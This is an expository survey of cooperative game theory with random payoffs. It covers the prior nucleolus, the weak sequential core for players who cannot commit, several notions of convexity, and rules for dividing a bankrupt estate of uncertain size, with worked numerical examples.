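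Now suppose the trio earns a uniform amount on [0, 8], no more than players 1 and 2 can earn without player 3. The median is 4, and the prior nucleolus is (20/9, 4/3, 4/9). Each pair could deliver its members' promised sums with probability 5/9, while the trio can with probability only 1/2. Player 1 can therefore object to player 3 by naming {1,2}. But player 3 can answer with {2,3}, which is just as likely to deliver, and every other objection has a similar answer. If the trio had promised 4/3 to each player, player 3 could not answer player 1's objection, because {1,2} could then deliver with probability 2/3 and {2,3} with probability only 1/3.

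So the prior nucleolus survives every objection, yet risk-neutral players would not stay together. The pairs earn 4, 3 and 2 on average, so a stable contract exists only if the trio averages at least 4.5. It averages 4. With proportional payments, the pairs get 3.56, 2.67 and 1.78 on average, and each would do better by leaving. The prior nucleolus selects the promise that is hardest to dispute, whether or not any split would keep the group together.

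### Size and correlation

Suijs and colleagues criticised this approach for assuming that all players are risk-neutral, which was their main reason for building a model with explicit preferences. But the players in Charnes and Granot's model are not quite risk-neutral. A risk-neutral pair would care how much more it could earn by leaving, whereas the excess measures only how likely the pair is to earn more.

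This can make the prior nucleolus unstable even when a stable split exists. In the earlier example of the trio that earns up to 12, suppose players 1 and 2 together earn 20 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. They still earn 4 on average, so the expected game is unchanged and has a core. But their excess is now 0.2 for any promise below 20, so giving them more money doesn't reduce it. The prior nucleolus therefore allocates the money to satisfy the other two pairs, which takes 6 for {1,3} and 4 for {2,3}. Player 2 gets nothing and player 1 gets at most 2. With proportional payments, players 1 and 2 together receive at most 2 on average, but they could expect 4 by leaving.

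The excess also depends only on the distribution of each coalition's own worth, not on how that worth varies with the total. Suppose that, in the original example, players 1 and 2 would always earn two thirds of what the trio earns. Their excess is 1/3, but with proportional payments they receive eight ninths of the total, so they never do worse than they would have alone. Now suppose that they would earn 8 minus two thirds of the trio's total, so they would earn most when the trio earns least. Their worth is still uniform on [0, 8] and their excess is still 1/3, but they would have earned more alone whenever the trio earns less than about 5.1, which happens 43 per cent of the time.

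Ignoring the correlation between coalitions' worths is reasonable when people compare their prospects before signing a binding contract. The tests for risk-neutral members, insurers and people who judge by quantiles also use each coalition's worth separately. The omission is more serious here because the players settle their payments after the worths are known, when two of them can see that they would have done better as a separate pair.

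### A nucleolus with preferences

*A Nucleolus for Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Suijs, 1996) extended the nucleolus to games in which the players have preferences over random payments. This nucleolus also exists in every such game, but unlike the earlier one, it belongs to the core whenever the core is nonempty. For one class of games, it can be found by calculating Schmeidler's nucleolus of a particular ordinary game. Suijs's book *Cooperative Decision-Making Under Risk* (2000) presents two versions of the nucleolus and relates them to the core and to certainty equivalents.

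For members whose certainty equivalents rise one for one with sure payments, the natural ordinary game to use is the one that determined stability for the insurers. If the members are risk-neutral, this is the expected game. In the example, the pairs' expected worths are 4, 3 and 2 and the trio's is 6, so the nucleolus is (3, 2, 1), which gives each pair 1 more than it would expect to earn alone. The players could implement this by taking one half, one third and one sixth of the actual total. The nucleolus is the same whether players 1 and 2 would earn a uniformly distributed amount or have a one-in-five chance of 20, because the average is 4 in both cases.

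The same method applies to the three cautious insurers, of whom 1 and 2 had opposite results. If that pair admits insurer 3, the three insurers' total certainty equivalent rises by 4/3, and stability alone does not determine how this gain is divided. The nucleolus, (1/3, 1/3, −4/3), splits the gain equally between insurer 3 and the pair. Under state prices, insurer 3 got two thirds of it.

If we measure excess in money rather than as a probability, we can also tell whether a coalition would leave. If the trio of risk-neutral players averages only 4, the nucleolus of the expected game is (7/3, 4/3, 1/3), and each pair's excess is 1/3, so each pair would gain by leaving. The nucleolus makes the largest excess as small as possible, so under any other split some pair would gain even more.

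## Partners who can leave once the outcome is known

In the cases so far, members had to keep to the contract whatever happened. Habis and Herings (2010), in *Transferable Utility Games with Uncertainty*, drop this assumption. In their model, the players discuss a contract before they know the state, but nobody can enforce it. Once they learn the state, they play an ordinary game with fixed worths, in which agreements are binding. The contract therefore holds only if no player or group would abandon it in any state. Grabisch and Lorenzini note that the other models in their survey focus on what players want before the state is known and assume that they later accept the result.

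### An equal split that does not last

Two players always earn 1 together, in either of two equally likely states. In state 1, player 1 can earn 1 alone and player 2 can earn nothing alone. In state 2, the roles are reversed. If both players are risk-averse, they prefer a sure 1/2 to an even chance of 1 or nothing.

The two players would like to agree on half each. But in state 1, player 1 can leave and take 1 instead of 0.5, and in state 2, player 2 can do the same. The only contract that neither player would leave gives everything to player 1 in state 1 and to player 2 in state 2. It wastes no money in either state, but both players would prefer the equal split if they could rely on it.

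How much the players can insure each other depends on what the lucky one could earn alone. If he could earn 0.9, he would accept 0.9 to stay, leaving 0.1 for the other player. If he could earn 0.5 or less, an equal split would last.

The insurers who pooled their claims are in the same position as these two players. Once the claims are known, a coalition's worth is the sum of its members' own results, so the only core split leaves each insurer with its own result. Three insurers with independent results saved 4 by pooling under a binding contract, but they save nothing without one.

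Habis and Herings say that a typical reason players can't commit is that no outside court can verify the state. That doesn't explain this example, because the total and the desired split are the same in both states. A court could order each player to take half without knowing which state had occurred. The players must lack the more basic ability to stop a partner from leaving with what he can earn alone. Countries lack this ability, and so do firms whose employees are free to resign.

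### Credible deviations

If contracts do not bind, the agreements that a coalition makes when it objects to a contract do not bind either. In the example, the players could object to the winner-takes-all contract by proposing half each, but they would not keep to it. Habis and Herings therefore count only objections that would last.

Before the state is known, a coalition S can deviate from a contract if it has other payments that all its members prefer and that add up to at most v_ω(S) in every state ω. After the players learn the state, S can deviate if it can divide v_ω(S) so that every member gets more than the contract pays him in that state. The definition of a credible deviation starts with the smallest coalitions:

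- a deviation by a single player is always credible;
- a deviation by a larger coalition is credible if no smaller coalition inside it has a credible deviation from the new payments, either immediately or in any later state.

The weak sequential core consists of the contracts for the grand coalition from which no coalition ever has a credible deviation.

In an ordinary game, this restriction makes no difference to which splits are stable, as Debraj Ray showed in 1989. Suppose S can block a split, but a smaller coalition inside S has a credible deviation from the payments S proposes. The smaller coalition's members then get more than S offered them, which was already more than they got in the original split. So the smaller coalition has a credible deviation from the original split too. Some deviations in an ordinary game are still not credible, because a pair can propose a division that one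 of its members would reject. Habis and Herings therefore overstate Ray's result when they describe it as showing that all deviations are credible in such a game.

The restriction does matter under uncertainty. When player 1 abandons the equal split in state 1, he gets 1, the same amount the winner-takes-all contract would have given him in that state. His departure therefore defeats the equal split but gives him no reason to object to the original contract.

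Kranich, Perea and Peters introduced the weak sequential core in *Core concepts for Dynamic TU Games* (2005), for players who face a known sequence of games. Under their definition, any counter-deviation made a deviation non-credible, even if the counter-deviation would not last either. Habis and Herings (2010) showed in *A Note on The Weak Sequential Core of Dynamic TU Games* that this definition can count a plan as stable even when the players have a lasting improvement on it. In their example, two players earn 1 together in each of two periods. Player 1 could earn 0.9 alone in the first period, and player 2 could earn 0.9 alone in the second. If player 1 takes everything in the first period and player 2 takes everything in the second, each has an average utility of 0.316. Both would rather divide the money 0.9 to 0.1 and then 0.1 to 0.9, for a utility of 0.344, and neither would leave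 that arrangement. Both would like it even better if player 1 got 0.455 and player 2 got 0.545 in each period, but player 2 would abandon this third plan in the second period. Under the original definition, the third plan still made a deviation to the second plan non-credible. Every other lasting improvement failed for the same reason, so the all-or-nothing plan counted as stable. The definition above avoids this error by requiring counter-deviations to be credible as well.

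### A test that does not require tracing every objection

Habis and Herings prove that a contract is in the weak sequential core if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. In every state, its payments are in the core of that state's game.
2. No coalition S can make all its members better off beforehand with payments that, in every state, are in the core of the game among the members of S alone.

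Suppose a contract is in the weak sequential core. Ray's argument gives the first condition. For the second, suppose that S had payments of the kind described. If this deviation were not credible, some smaller coalition inside S would have a credible deviation from it. That deviation would have to come before the state is known, because no smaller coalition could gain by leaving S in any state. Its members would do better than under S's payments, and so better than under the original contract. Either way, some coalition would have a credible deviation from the original contract, which contradicts the assumption that the contract is in the weak sequential core.

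Now suppose that a contract meets both conditions but S has a credible deviation. By the first condition, S must deviate before the state is known. Among the credible deviations of S that are at least as good for every member, take the one with the highest total utility. A highest one exists because each member of a group must get at least what he could earn alone in every state, or he would leave. No smaller coalition can block these payments in any state, since the deviation is credible. S as a whole also cannot give every member more in any state, since that would raise the total utility. The payments are therefore in the core of the game among the members of S in every state, which contradicts the second condition.

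The first condition guarantees each coalition at least v_ω(S) in every state. A coalition that leaves before the state is known therefore never has more money to divide than the contract pays its members, who can gain only by moving payments between states. Risk-neutral players who agree on the probabilities gain nothing from such moves, so for them a contract is stable exactly when it is in the core in every state. The same requirement can also serve as a safety standard when nobody knows the probabilities.

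For the trio that earns 60 or 140 while each pair earns 60, no such contract exists, however unlikely the low state is, because the game in that state has an empty core. With binding contracts, a probability of 3/8 for the high state was enough.

### Three players with no stable contract

Even if every state's game has a core, risk-averse players may have no stable contract. The following worths come from Habis and Herings (2011), the later version of the same paper, and the two states are equally likely:

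| Coalition | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 5 | 50 |
| {2} | 50 | 5 |
| {3} | 10 | 10 |
| {1,2} | 140 | 140 |
| {1,3} | 20 | 140 |
| {2,3} | 140 | 20 |
| {1,2,3} | 150 | 150 |

In state 1, players 1 and 2 can earn 140 without player 3, so player 3 gets at most 10 of the 150. Players 2 and 3 can also earn 140 without player 1, so player 1 gets at most 10. But players 1 and 3 can earn 20 as a pair, so each gets exactly 10, and the only core split is (10, 130, 10). In state 2, players 1 and 2 swap roles, and the only core split is (130, 10, 10).

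By the first condition, a stable contract must pay these amounts, so players 1 and 2 would each get 10 or 130, depending on the state. In the 2010 version, every player's utility from a payment t is 1 − exp(−t/10). The expected utility of this gamble is about 0.816, which is also the utility of a certain payment of about 17.

Players 1 and 2 can do much better as a pair. They earn 140 in both states, so each can get 70 for certain, which has a utility of about 0.999. Neither would leave the pair later, because neither could earn more than 50 alone. The deviation is therefore credible and rules out the only candidate, so the weak sequential core is empty.

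This conclusion depends on the assumption, stated by Habis and Herings in the note on sequences of games, that players who deviate can no longer work with anyone outside their coalition. Only coalitions inside the pair can therefore undo its agreement. Suppose instead that players could return to outsiders, and that state 1 occurs after the pair has formed. Player 3, who would earn 10 alone, could offer 100 to player 2 out of the 140 they can earn together. Player 2 would accept, since he gets only 70 in the pair. In state 2, player 3 could make the same offer to player 1. The pair's promise of 70 each would then be no safer than a promise by all three. The model lets players 1 and 2 commit to never dealing with player 3 again, although they cannot commit to anything else.

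### The same players with binding contracts

Now suppose the players can make a binding agreement before the outcome is known. The average of the two core splits is (70, 70, 10), and the three can use this split in both states because their total is always 150. In the expected game, {1,2} is worth 140 and the other two pairs are worth 80 each. On their own, players 1, 2 and 3 earn an average of 27.5, 27.5 and 10. No coalition can therefore expect to earn more than its members receive under this split.

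If S deviated, a risk-averse member would accept a new contract only if it paid him more on average than his sure payment, since risk can only make the contract less attractive. The members' expected payments would then total more than S earns on average, which is impossible. So no coalition can block (70, 70, 10), even though nobody's worth or attitude to risk has changed.

Other binding contracts are stable too. With the exponential utility above, player 3 gets 10 in all of them, and players 1 and 2 share the remaining 140 so that neither gets less than about 23.8. If player 1 got less, for example, he could do better with player 3, since those two value their uncertain earnings at 33.8 in total. Even the worst of these contracts is better for players 1 and 2 than the gamble between 10 and 130.

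If contracts are binding, the grand coalition is stable for every group of risk-averse players whose game has a core in each state. As with the insurers, the grand coalition can pay each player the weighted average of what the smaller coalitions' contracts would pay him. These payments are feasible because the game in every state is balanced, and because the players are risk-averse, none is worse off than under the contract he likes least. The game over contracts therefore meets the condition in Scarf's 1967 theorem and has a core. Shapley uses the same averaging for traders who exchange and produce goods. He assumes only that utility functions are quasi-concave, which ensures that an average is no worse than the worst contract in it.

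Scarf's theorem also requires a limit on how far a coalition can raise its members' utilities while keeping each member at least as well off as he would be alone. This condition can fail when players like risk. Suppose two players earn 1 each alone and 3 in total together in both of two equally likely states, and each maximises the expected value of exp(t), where t is his payment. If contracts bind, adding a large enough bet on the state improves any contract for both players, so no contract is stable. If they can leave once the state is known, the loser of a bet would leave rather than accept less than 1. The largest bet that keeps both players in the coalition gives the winner 2 and the loser 1, and this contract is stable.

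Commitment can also make a particular contract unstable among cautious players. In the sale at an unknown price, one possible contract lets player 3 keep the whole price and bear all the risk. If the players have exponential utility and must commit before learning the price, this contract is unstable, because players 1 and 3 could both gain if player 1 bought half the revenue for a fixed sum. If player 1 can walk away after learning the price, he will not pay that sum when the price is low. Player 3 then cannot sell the risk, so the original contract is stable.

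### Repeated dealings

Players who meet again and again may keep a promise that they would break if they met once. Suppose the two players from the first example face a new draw of the state every period and value a payment one period later at δ times its present value. Both maximise the expected square root of their payments, and a player who leaves stays alone forever. Half each gives a player a utility of 0.707 per period. By leaving when he is lucky, he gains 0.293 at once, but his expected utility is 0.5 in every later period, a loss of 0.207 each time. He stays if

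0.207 · δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.293,

which means that δ must be at least about 0.59. The fear of losing the insurance then does the work of a court.

Predtetchinski studied infinite-horizon games of this kind, in which the state determines the game in each period, in *The Strong Sequential Core for Stationary Cooperative Games* (2007). He proved that stable contracts exist if the games meet certain balancedness conditions and δ is close enough to 1. His test of stability is stricter than the weak sequential core, because a coalition may object at any time with any deviation, credible or not. No contract passes this test when the two players meet only once, because both players can object to the winner-takes-all contract by proposing half each, and the lucky player can object to any other contract once the outcome is known.

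Kranich, Perea and Peters defined the two sequential cores and a classical core, in which coalitions can leave only at the start, as under binding contracts. The three-player example has a classical core but no weak sequential core.

Lehrer and Scarsini take a related approach in *On the Core of Dynamic Cooperative Games* (2012), where earlier payments can affect what coalitions can earn later. They define a credible core and prove that an allocation belongs to it exactly when no coalition can gain from a single deviation after any history. They note that the payments in a given period need not be in the core of that period's game. Paying each player half is an example, since the lucky player could earn 1 alone.

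Players may be able to commit themselves for some states but not for others. In *Cooperation Under Incomplete Contracting* (2009), Habis and Herings compare five versions of the core for traders who can make such commitments only with a limited set of financial assets. Predtetchinski, Herings and Perea showed in *The weak sequential core for two period economies* (2006) that the weak sequential core can be empty in these economies too.

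### Convexity in every state

Habis and Herings showed that if the game in every state is convex, the weak sequential core is nonempty, so a stable contract exists without any commitment. This condition depends only on the worths.

In the proof, players join the coalition one at a time, in the same order in every state, and each receives the value he adds by joining, as in an ordinary convex game. These payments are in the core of every state's game, so no group of players can gain by leaving after learning the state.

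Suppose that a coalition S deviates beforehand with payments that are in the core of its own game in every state. Let i be the member of S who comes last in the order. The other members must get at least v_ω(S \ {i}), where S \ {i} is S without player i, so player i gets at most

v_ω(S) − v_ω(S \ {i}).

Under the original contract, he arrived after all the other members of S, and possibly after other people too. By convexity, he received at least this amount. He therefore does not gain in any state and has no reason to join the deviation.

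The proof uses only that player i prefers more money to less in each state. He may like or dislike risk and may disagree with the others about the probabilities. Two-player games are convex whenever they have a core, so, unlike in the three-player example, two players have a stable contract exactly when their game has a core in every state.

Using the same order in every state is important. Suppose that three players earn 120 together in each of two equally likely states, each pair earns 60 and single players earn nothing. This game is convex. If the order is 1, 2, 3 in the first state and 3, 2, 1 in the second, the players receive (0, 60, 60) and (60, 60, 0). Both splits are in the core, but players 1 and 3 each face a gamble between 0 and 60. If they are risk-averse, they would prefer to leave as a pair and take a sure 30 each. A rule that selects a core split in every state can therefore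 give players a reason to leave before the state is known. In *Stochastic bankruptcy games* (2013), Habis and Herings found that most well-known rules for dividing an estate have this problem.

Paying players what they add when they join in one fixed order does not guarantee a stable contract, even if the payments are in the core in every state. In the three-player example with no stable contract, the order 3, 2, 1 gives the two core splits, (10, 130, 10) and (130, 10, 10). But in state 1, player 1 adds 90 to player 2 alone and only 10 to players 2 and 3 together. Because this violates convexity, players 1 and 2 can offer each other more than the contract does.

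Habis and Herings also show that exactness is too weak. A game is exact if, for each coalition, some core split gives that coalition exactly its worth. With three players this is the same as convexity, but with more players it is weaker. Their example has five players and six equally likely states. In one state, a coalition's worth is the smaller of its totals under two lists of payments, (2, 1, 3, 0, 2) and (0, 5, 1, 2, 0). The core consists of these two lists and all their weighted averages, so the first three players always get 6 in total and the last two get 2. Across the six states, the first three players rotate their roles and the last two sometimes swap theirs.

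If the payments to players 4 and 5 vary between states, these two can leave together and each take his average payment for certain. A stable contract must therefore pay each of them a constant amount. One contract that does so pays both of them 1 in every state, while the first three players get 1, 3 and 2 in rotation. But those three could leave and take a sure 2 each, and the same is true of every other contract with constant payments to players 4 and 5, so no contract is stable.

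The averaging argument for binding contracts does not work here because it can lead to payments outside the core. In the three-player example, players 1 and 2 can secure 70 each without player 3, and player 3 can secure 10 alone. To match these amounts, the grand coalition would have to pay (70, 70, 10), but players 2 and 3 would then leave in state 1 to earn 140 instead of 80. *The non-emptiness of the weak sequential core of a transferable utility game* (Németh and Pintér, 2017) gives an exact condition for a stable contract to exist, called uniform P-balancedness on the cores. Convexity in every state is sufficient but not necessary. For example, when each pair in the trio that earns 90 or 140 can earn 60 in the first state and 75 in the second, neither game is convex, but the trio has a stable contract if its members are risk-neutral.

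## A bankrupt estate of unknown size: which division rules hold

When a debtor dies or a firm fails, the creditors often have to divide less than the total of their claims. The resulting game is convex whatever the size of the estate, so some contract is stable even if nobody can commit to it, by the theorem on convexity in every state. But creditors usually divide an estate by a rule, such as payment in proportion to claims, and a particular rule can produce an unstable contract.

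### When everyone knows the size of the estate

Let E be the estate and c_i the claim of player i, and suppose that the claims add up to at least E. In 1982, Barry O'Neill turned this problem into a game by assuming that a coalition can secure only what remains after it has paid everybody else in full:

v(S) = max{E − c(N \ S), 0},

where c(N \ S) is the total of the claims outside S.

To see that the game is convex, let L be the amount by which all the claims together exceed the estate. Then v(S) = max{c(S) − L, 0}, so a coalition earns nothing until its claims exceed L, and then one unit for each further unit of claims. When a claimant joins a small coalition, part or all of his claim may go toward reaching L. No more of his claim is used this way if he joins a larger coalition containing the first, so he adds at least as much to it.

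The core is the set of splits of E that pay each player between zero and his full claim. If nobody gets more than his claim, the players outside S get at most c(N \ S), so S gets at least E − c(N \ S) and cannot block. Conversely, if player i got more than c_i, the others could pay him c_i and keep the rest. Habis and Herings define a division rule as any method that pays out the whole estate within these limits, so every rule is stable when the estate is known.

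When the estate is random, only the expected game matters if the players are risk-neutral and the contract is binding. The expected game is an average of convex games, so it is also convex. The rules need to be checked more carefully when some players are not risk-neutral or when nobody can enforce the contract.

### Fixed fractions without side payments

Timmer, Borm and Tijs (2005), in *Convexity in Stochastic Cooperative Situations*, give the example of a widower's children who each claim a fixed sum from the sale of his property. The children want to agree now on each child's fraction of the proceeds. The contract is binding and contains no side payments, which Timmer and colleagues think creditors are unlikely to arrange among themselves. A coalition that leaves must also divide its random worth in fixed fractions.

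Without side payments, each player needs an exchange rate between random payoffs, which is the multiple of one payoff that he considers as good as another. How a sure extra sum changes his certainty equivalent no longer matters. The rate is the ratio of the two averages if he judges payoffs by expected value, or of the two quantiles if he judges them by a quantile. *Applications of stochastic cooperative game theory to renewable energy prediction problems* (Muller, 2018) replaces the original condition with a simpler one, that a fraction p of a payoff is worth p times as much as the whole.

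In the main example of Timmer and colleagues, players 1, 2 and 3 claim 200, 180 and 100. The estate is 200, 300 or 400, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The coalitions' worths are:

| Coalition | Estate 200 | Estate 300 | Estate 400 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0 | 20 | 120 | 40 |
| {2} | 0 | 0 | 100 | 25 |
| {3} | 0 | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| {1,2} | 100 | 200 | 300 | 200 |
| {1,3} | 20 | 120 | 220 | 120 |
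| {2,3} | 0 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| {1,2,3} | 200 | 300 | 400 | 300 |

Player 1 judges by expected value. Players 2 and 3 judge by quantiles, at levels 0.75 and 0.9. At these levels the quantile is the highest possible value, so both players look only at the column for an estate of 400, even though its probability is only 1/4.

Let p_1, p_2 and p_3 be the players' fractions of the estate. Player 1 values his fraction at 300p_1 and player 2 values his at 400p_2. If these two left as a pair, player 1 would need the fraction 300p_1/200 of the pair's worth to be as well off as before, and player 2 would need 400p_2/300. If the two fractions add up to less than 1, something is left over and both can gain. The pair therefore stays only if 3p_1/2 + 4p_2/3 ≥ 1. Repeating this for the other pairs and clearing denominators gives

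9p_1 + 8p_2 ≥ 6, 11p_1 + 8p_3 ≥ 22/5, p_2 + p_3 ≥ 1/2.

Each player must also get at least what they could get alone, so p_1 ≥ 2/15, p_2 ≥ 1/4 and p_3 ≥ 1/20. Together, the conditions limit player 1 to between 1/5 and 1/2 of the estate.

### Payment by order of arrival

In an ordinary convex game, paying each player the worth he adds when he joins the coalition always gives a division in the core. To do the same when worths are random, one has to convert what each player has already received into a fraction of the larger coalition's worth.

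Take the order 1, 2, 3. Player 1 starts with his own worth, which averages 40. When player 2 arrives, the pair's worth averages 200, so player 1 needs a fifth of it and player 2 gets the other four fifths. Player 2 values this at 240, four fifths of 300. When player 3 arrives, player 1 needs 40/300 of the estate and player 2 needs 240/400. That leaves 4/15 for player 3. The list of fractions that results from such an order is called a marginal vector. There are six of them:

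| Order of arrival | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Blocked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.133 | 0.600 | 0.267 | {1,3} |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.133 | 0.500 | 0.367 | {1,2} |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.444 | 0.250 | 0.306 | nobody |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | nobody |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.364 | 0.586 | 0.050 | nobody |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.050 | nobody |
| Average | 0.346 | 0.439 | 0.215 | nobody |

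The first two orders fail because player 1 gets only what he could get alone, 2/15, while every stable split gives him at least 1/5. In the first order, players 1 and 3 value their fractions at 40 and 107. If they left and divided their joint worth 40 to 60, they would value their parts at 48 and 132, so both would gain.

Player 3 also adds less to the larger coalition here. If he joined player 1 alone, player 1 would need a third of the pair's worth, and player 3 would value the remaining two thirds at 147. If he joins players 1 and 2, he values what he gets at only 107. This is because the worth of a small coalition is riskier relative to its average. The best outcome for {1,3} is 1.83 times its average, compared with 1.33 times for the estate. A player who looks only at the best outcome is therefore too easily drawn to small coalitions.

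The last row is the Shapley value, which is in the core. The left-hand sides of the three pair conditions are 6.63, 5.52 and 0.65, all above the required 6, 4.4 and 0.5. If all three players judged by expected value, the Shapley value would be (0.428, 0.369, 0.203). Players 2 and 3 are optimistic, so their outside options look better to them, which raises their shares and lowers player 1's.

### The proportional split

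Division in proportion to claims gives the fractions (0.417, 0.375, 0.208), which are also in the core. Proportional division is stable in the model for any fixed claims, any random estate and any attitudes to risk, provided that no player prefers a payment that is never higher than the alternative.

To see why, let p(S) be the total fraction that goes to coalition S. Proportional division is a rule, so S gets at least its own worth in every state, that is, p(S)E ≥ v(S). Suppose S leaves and gives each member i the fraction q_i of v(S). Member i then gets at most q_i p(S)E, so he can gain only if q_i p(S) > p_i. If every member gained, adding these inequalities would give p(S) > p(S), which is impossible.

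Some other stable splits are harder to defend. The marginal vector for the order 3, 1, 2 pays player 2 about 235 when the estate is 400, although he claims only 180. The core rules this out when the estate is known, but with fixed fractions players 1 and 3 can accept it in exchange for larger payments in other states. The proportional split never pays anybody more than he claims.

The ban on side payments also matters. Under the Shapley value, player 1 values his fraction at 104, but player 2 would value the same fraction at 138. If they could trade, player 1 could sell it to player 2 for 120, and both would gain. Every stable split in the example gives player 1 a positive fraction, so the players would renegotiate all of them if side payments were allowed. With linear sharing rules, the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} would be worth 300, 220 and 200 and the trio 400, so player 1 would get at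 least 120 in any stable split.

In this example, the model also excludes cautious players who judge a random payoff by a quantile below the 0.75 level. It requires every player to place a positive value on every worth that is not always zero, but these players would value player 3's worth alone at zero, because player 3 alone would get something only if the estate is 400. The argument for the proportional split does not use this requirement, so it covers such players too.

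### Three kinds of convexity

For sure payoffs, the following three statements are equivalent:

- any group adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one inside it;
- any single player does so;
- all marginal vectors are in the core.

Timmer and colleagues turn each of them into a definition for random payoffs. A random worth has no single value that all players agree on, so the first two definitions compare offers instead of amounts. In these definitions, a group U could join either a coalition S or a larger coalition T that contains S. For any division of the worth of S and U together that leaves the members of S no worse off than before, T and U together must be able to match what the members of U receive while leaving the members of T no worse off. A game is coalitional-merge convex if it meets this condition and separate coalitions never lose by merging. It is individual-merge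 convex if the condition holds when U is a single player, and marginal convex if all marginal vectors are in the core.

Coalitional-merge convexity implies individual-merge convexity, which implies marginal convexity, and each of the three guarantees a nonempty core. Individual-merge convexity implies marginal convexity for much the same reason as with deterministic payoffs. It ensures that the last player to arrive gets at least as much as he could from any smaller group whose members keep what they have.

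The converse of the second implication fails. In one example, single players earn nothing, while the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} earn a sure 3, 2 and 6. The trio's payoff is uniform on [5, 15], and players 1, 2 and 3 value it at the quantiles 6, 10 and 14, respectively. All six marginal vectors are in the core. But suppose player 2 could get the whole 6 from his partnership with player 3, and player 1 could get the whole 3 from his partnership with player 2. To match both offers, the trio would have to give player 1 half of its payoff and player 2 three fifths, which add up to more than the whole payoff. If player 3 got the 6 instead, he would need only three sevenths of the trio's payoff, and the trio could match both offers. Whether a new member can join a coalition therefore depends on how the coalition has divided its worth.

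With three players, individual-merge and coalitional-merge convexity are equivalent. Timmer and colleagues could not settle whether they are also equivalent with four or more. Hendrickx, Borm and Timmer (2000), in *On Convexity for NTU-Games*, show that they are not equivalent in the wider class of games in which payoffs need not be transferable. In their four-player example, the pairs {1,2} and {3,4} can each give both members 1, but all four players together can divide only 3. Players can join coalitions one at a time without a loss, but the two pairs cannot merge without one. This does not answer the original question, because the members of these pairs cannot shift payoffs between themselves, whereas the members of a coalition that divides a random total in fractions can.

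Suijs and Borm's earlier notion of convexity also concerns whole groups joining, but it allows side payments. It too guarantees a core. For players whose certainty equivalents rise one for one with sure payments, the random game is convex exactly when the associated ordinary game is. With side payments, the estate is not convex in this sense either, because player 3 adds 180 by joining player 1 but only 100 by joining players 1 and 2. It still has a core, since the pairs' worths add up to 720, less than twice the trio's 400.

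If all players judge payoffs by expected value, the estate satisfies all three of Timmer and colleagues' definitions. The failures above come from the players' preferences, since the worths form a convex game in every state.

### When the average is not stable

If a fraction of a payoff is always worth that fraction of the whole payoff's value, every core condition is linear in the fractions. In that case, an average of core splits is also a core split, so the Shapley value is stable in every marginal convex game.

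Timmer and colleagues show that this can fail for other preferences. In their example, each player alone earns nothing, each pair earns a sure 1, and the trio earns a uniform amount on [2, 3]. Players 1 and 3 judge payoffs by expected value. Player 2 values a fraction p of the trio's payoff the same as a sure 64p⁶, so half of it is worth 1 to him but a quarter is worth only 1/64. Of the six marginal vectors, two give him nothing, two give him half of the trio's payoff, and two give him three fifths. All six are in the core, because he either gets enough to be satisfied or leaves enough for the other two.

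On average, however, player 2 gets 11/30, which he values at 0.16, and player 1 gets 19/60 and values it at 0.79. These values total 0.95, but the two could earn 1 as a pair, so they leave. The core of this game consists of two separate pieces, and the average falls between them.

Random payoffs also make the Shapley value ambiguous. In *On Three Shapley-Like Solutions for Cooperative Games with Random Payoffs*, Timmer, Borm and Tijs (2000) show that three formulas that agree when payoffs are certain can give different splits when payoffs are random. One formula averages the marginal vectors. Another gives each coalition a dividend, which is what remains of its worth after its smaller subcoalitions have received theirs, and splits this equally among the members. For the estate, the dividend formula gives (0.325, 0.446, 0.229) instead of (0.346, 0.439, 0.215). Both splits are stable, but player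 1 would prefer the second.

### The three widows

Habis and Herings test division rules under different assumptions. Payments can now depend on the state in any way, but nobody can enforce the contract, so it has to be in the weak sequential core. Their example comes from the Talmud. A man leaves three widows, with claims of 100, 200 and 300, and an estate of 100, 200 or 300. They make the three sizes equally likely. The rules pay the first, second and third widows as follows:

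| Rule | Estate 100 | Estate 200 | Estate 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 16.7, 33.3, 50 | 33.3, 66.7, 100 | 50, 100, 150 |
| Adjusted proportional | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 40, 80, 80 | 50, 100, 150 |
| Talmud | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 50, 75, 75 | 50, 100, 150 |
| Random arrival | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 33.3, 83.3, 83.3 | 50, 100, 150 |
| Constrained equal losses | 0, 0, 100 | 0, 50, 150 | 0, 100, 200 |
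| Constrained equal awards | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 66.7, 66.7, 66.7 | 100, 100, 100 |

In this example, the adjusted proportional rule cuts any claim larger than the estate down to the size of the estate before dividing the estate in proportion to the claims. The Talmud rule pays equal amounts up to half of each claim, and if the estate exceeds half the total claims, it equalises losses instead. Random arrival pays the widows in full in the order they arrive until the money runs out, and averages the payments over all orders. This average is the Shapley value of the game for each estate. Constrained equal losses gives everyone the same shortfall, except that nobody has to pay in. Constrained equal awards pays everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than her claim.

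All these payments are in the core in every state, so no widow or group of widows would leave once the estate is known. The danger comes earlier, when the widows can still agree on something better. Suppose that each widow values a payment x at 1000x − x², which makes her risk-averse. Now consider these changes:

| Widow | Estate 100 | Estate 200 | Estate 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −9 | 0 | +10 |
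| Second | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Third | +9 | 0 | −11 |

The widows could deviate from the Talmud rule by agreeing to a new contract. When the estate is 100, the first widow's payment would fall from 33.3 to 24.3, which lowers her utility by 8,481. When the estate is 300, her payment would rise from 50 to 60, which raises her utility by 8,900. The third widow's utility would rise by 8,319 in the first case and fall by 7,821 in the second. The second widow would get 1 more when the estate is 300. The two cases are equally likely, so all three widows gain in expected utility. Every payment is still between zero and the widow's claim, so nobody would abandon the new contract later, and the deviation is credible.

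The adjusted proportional and random arrival rules make the same payments as the Talmud rule in the two states that change, so the deviation defeats them too. It also defeats the proportional rule. Under all four rules, the third widow's payment depends much more on the size of the estate than the first widow's does, so the third widow will give up a larger amount when the estate is large to gain a smaller amount when it is small.

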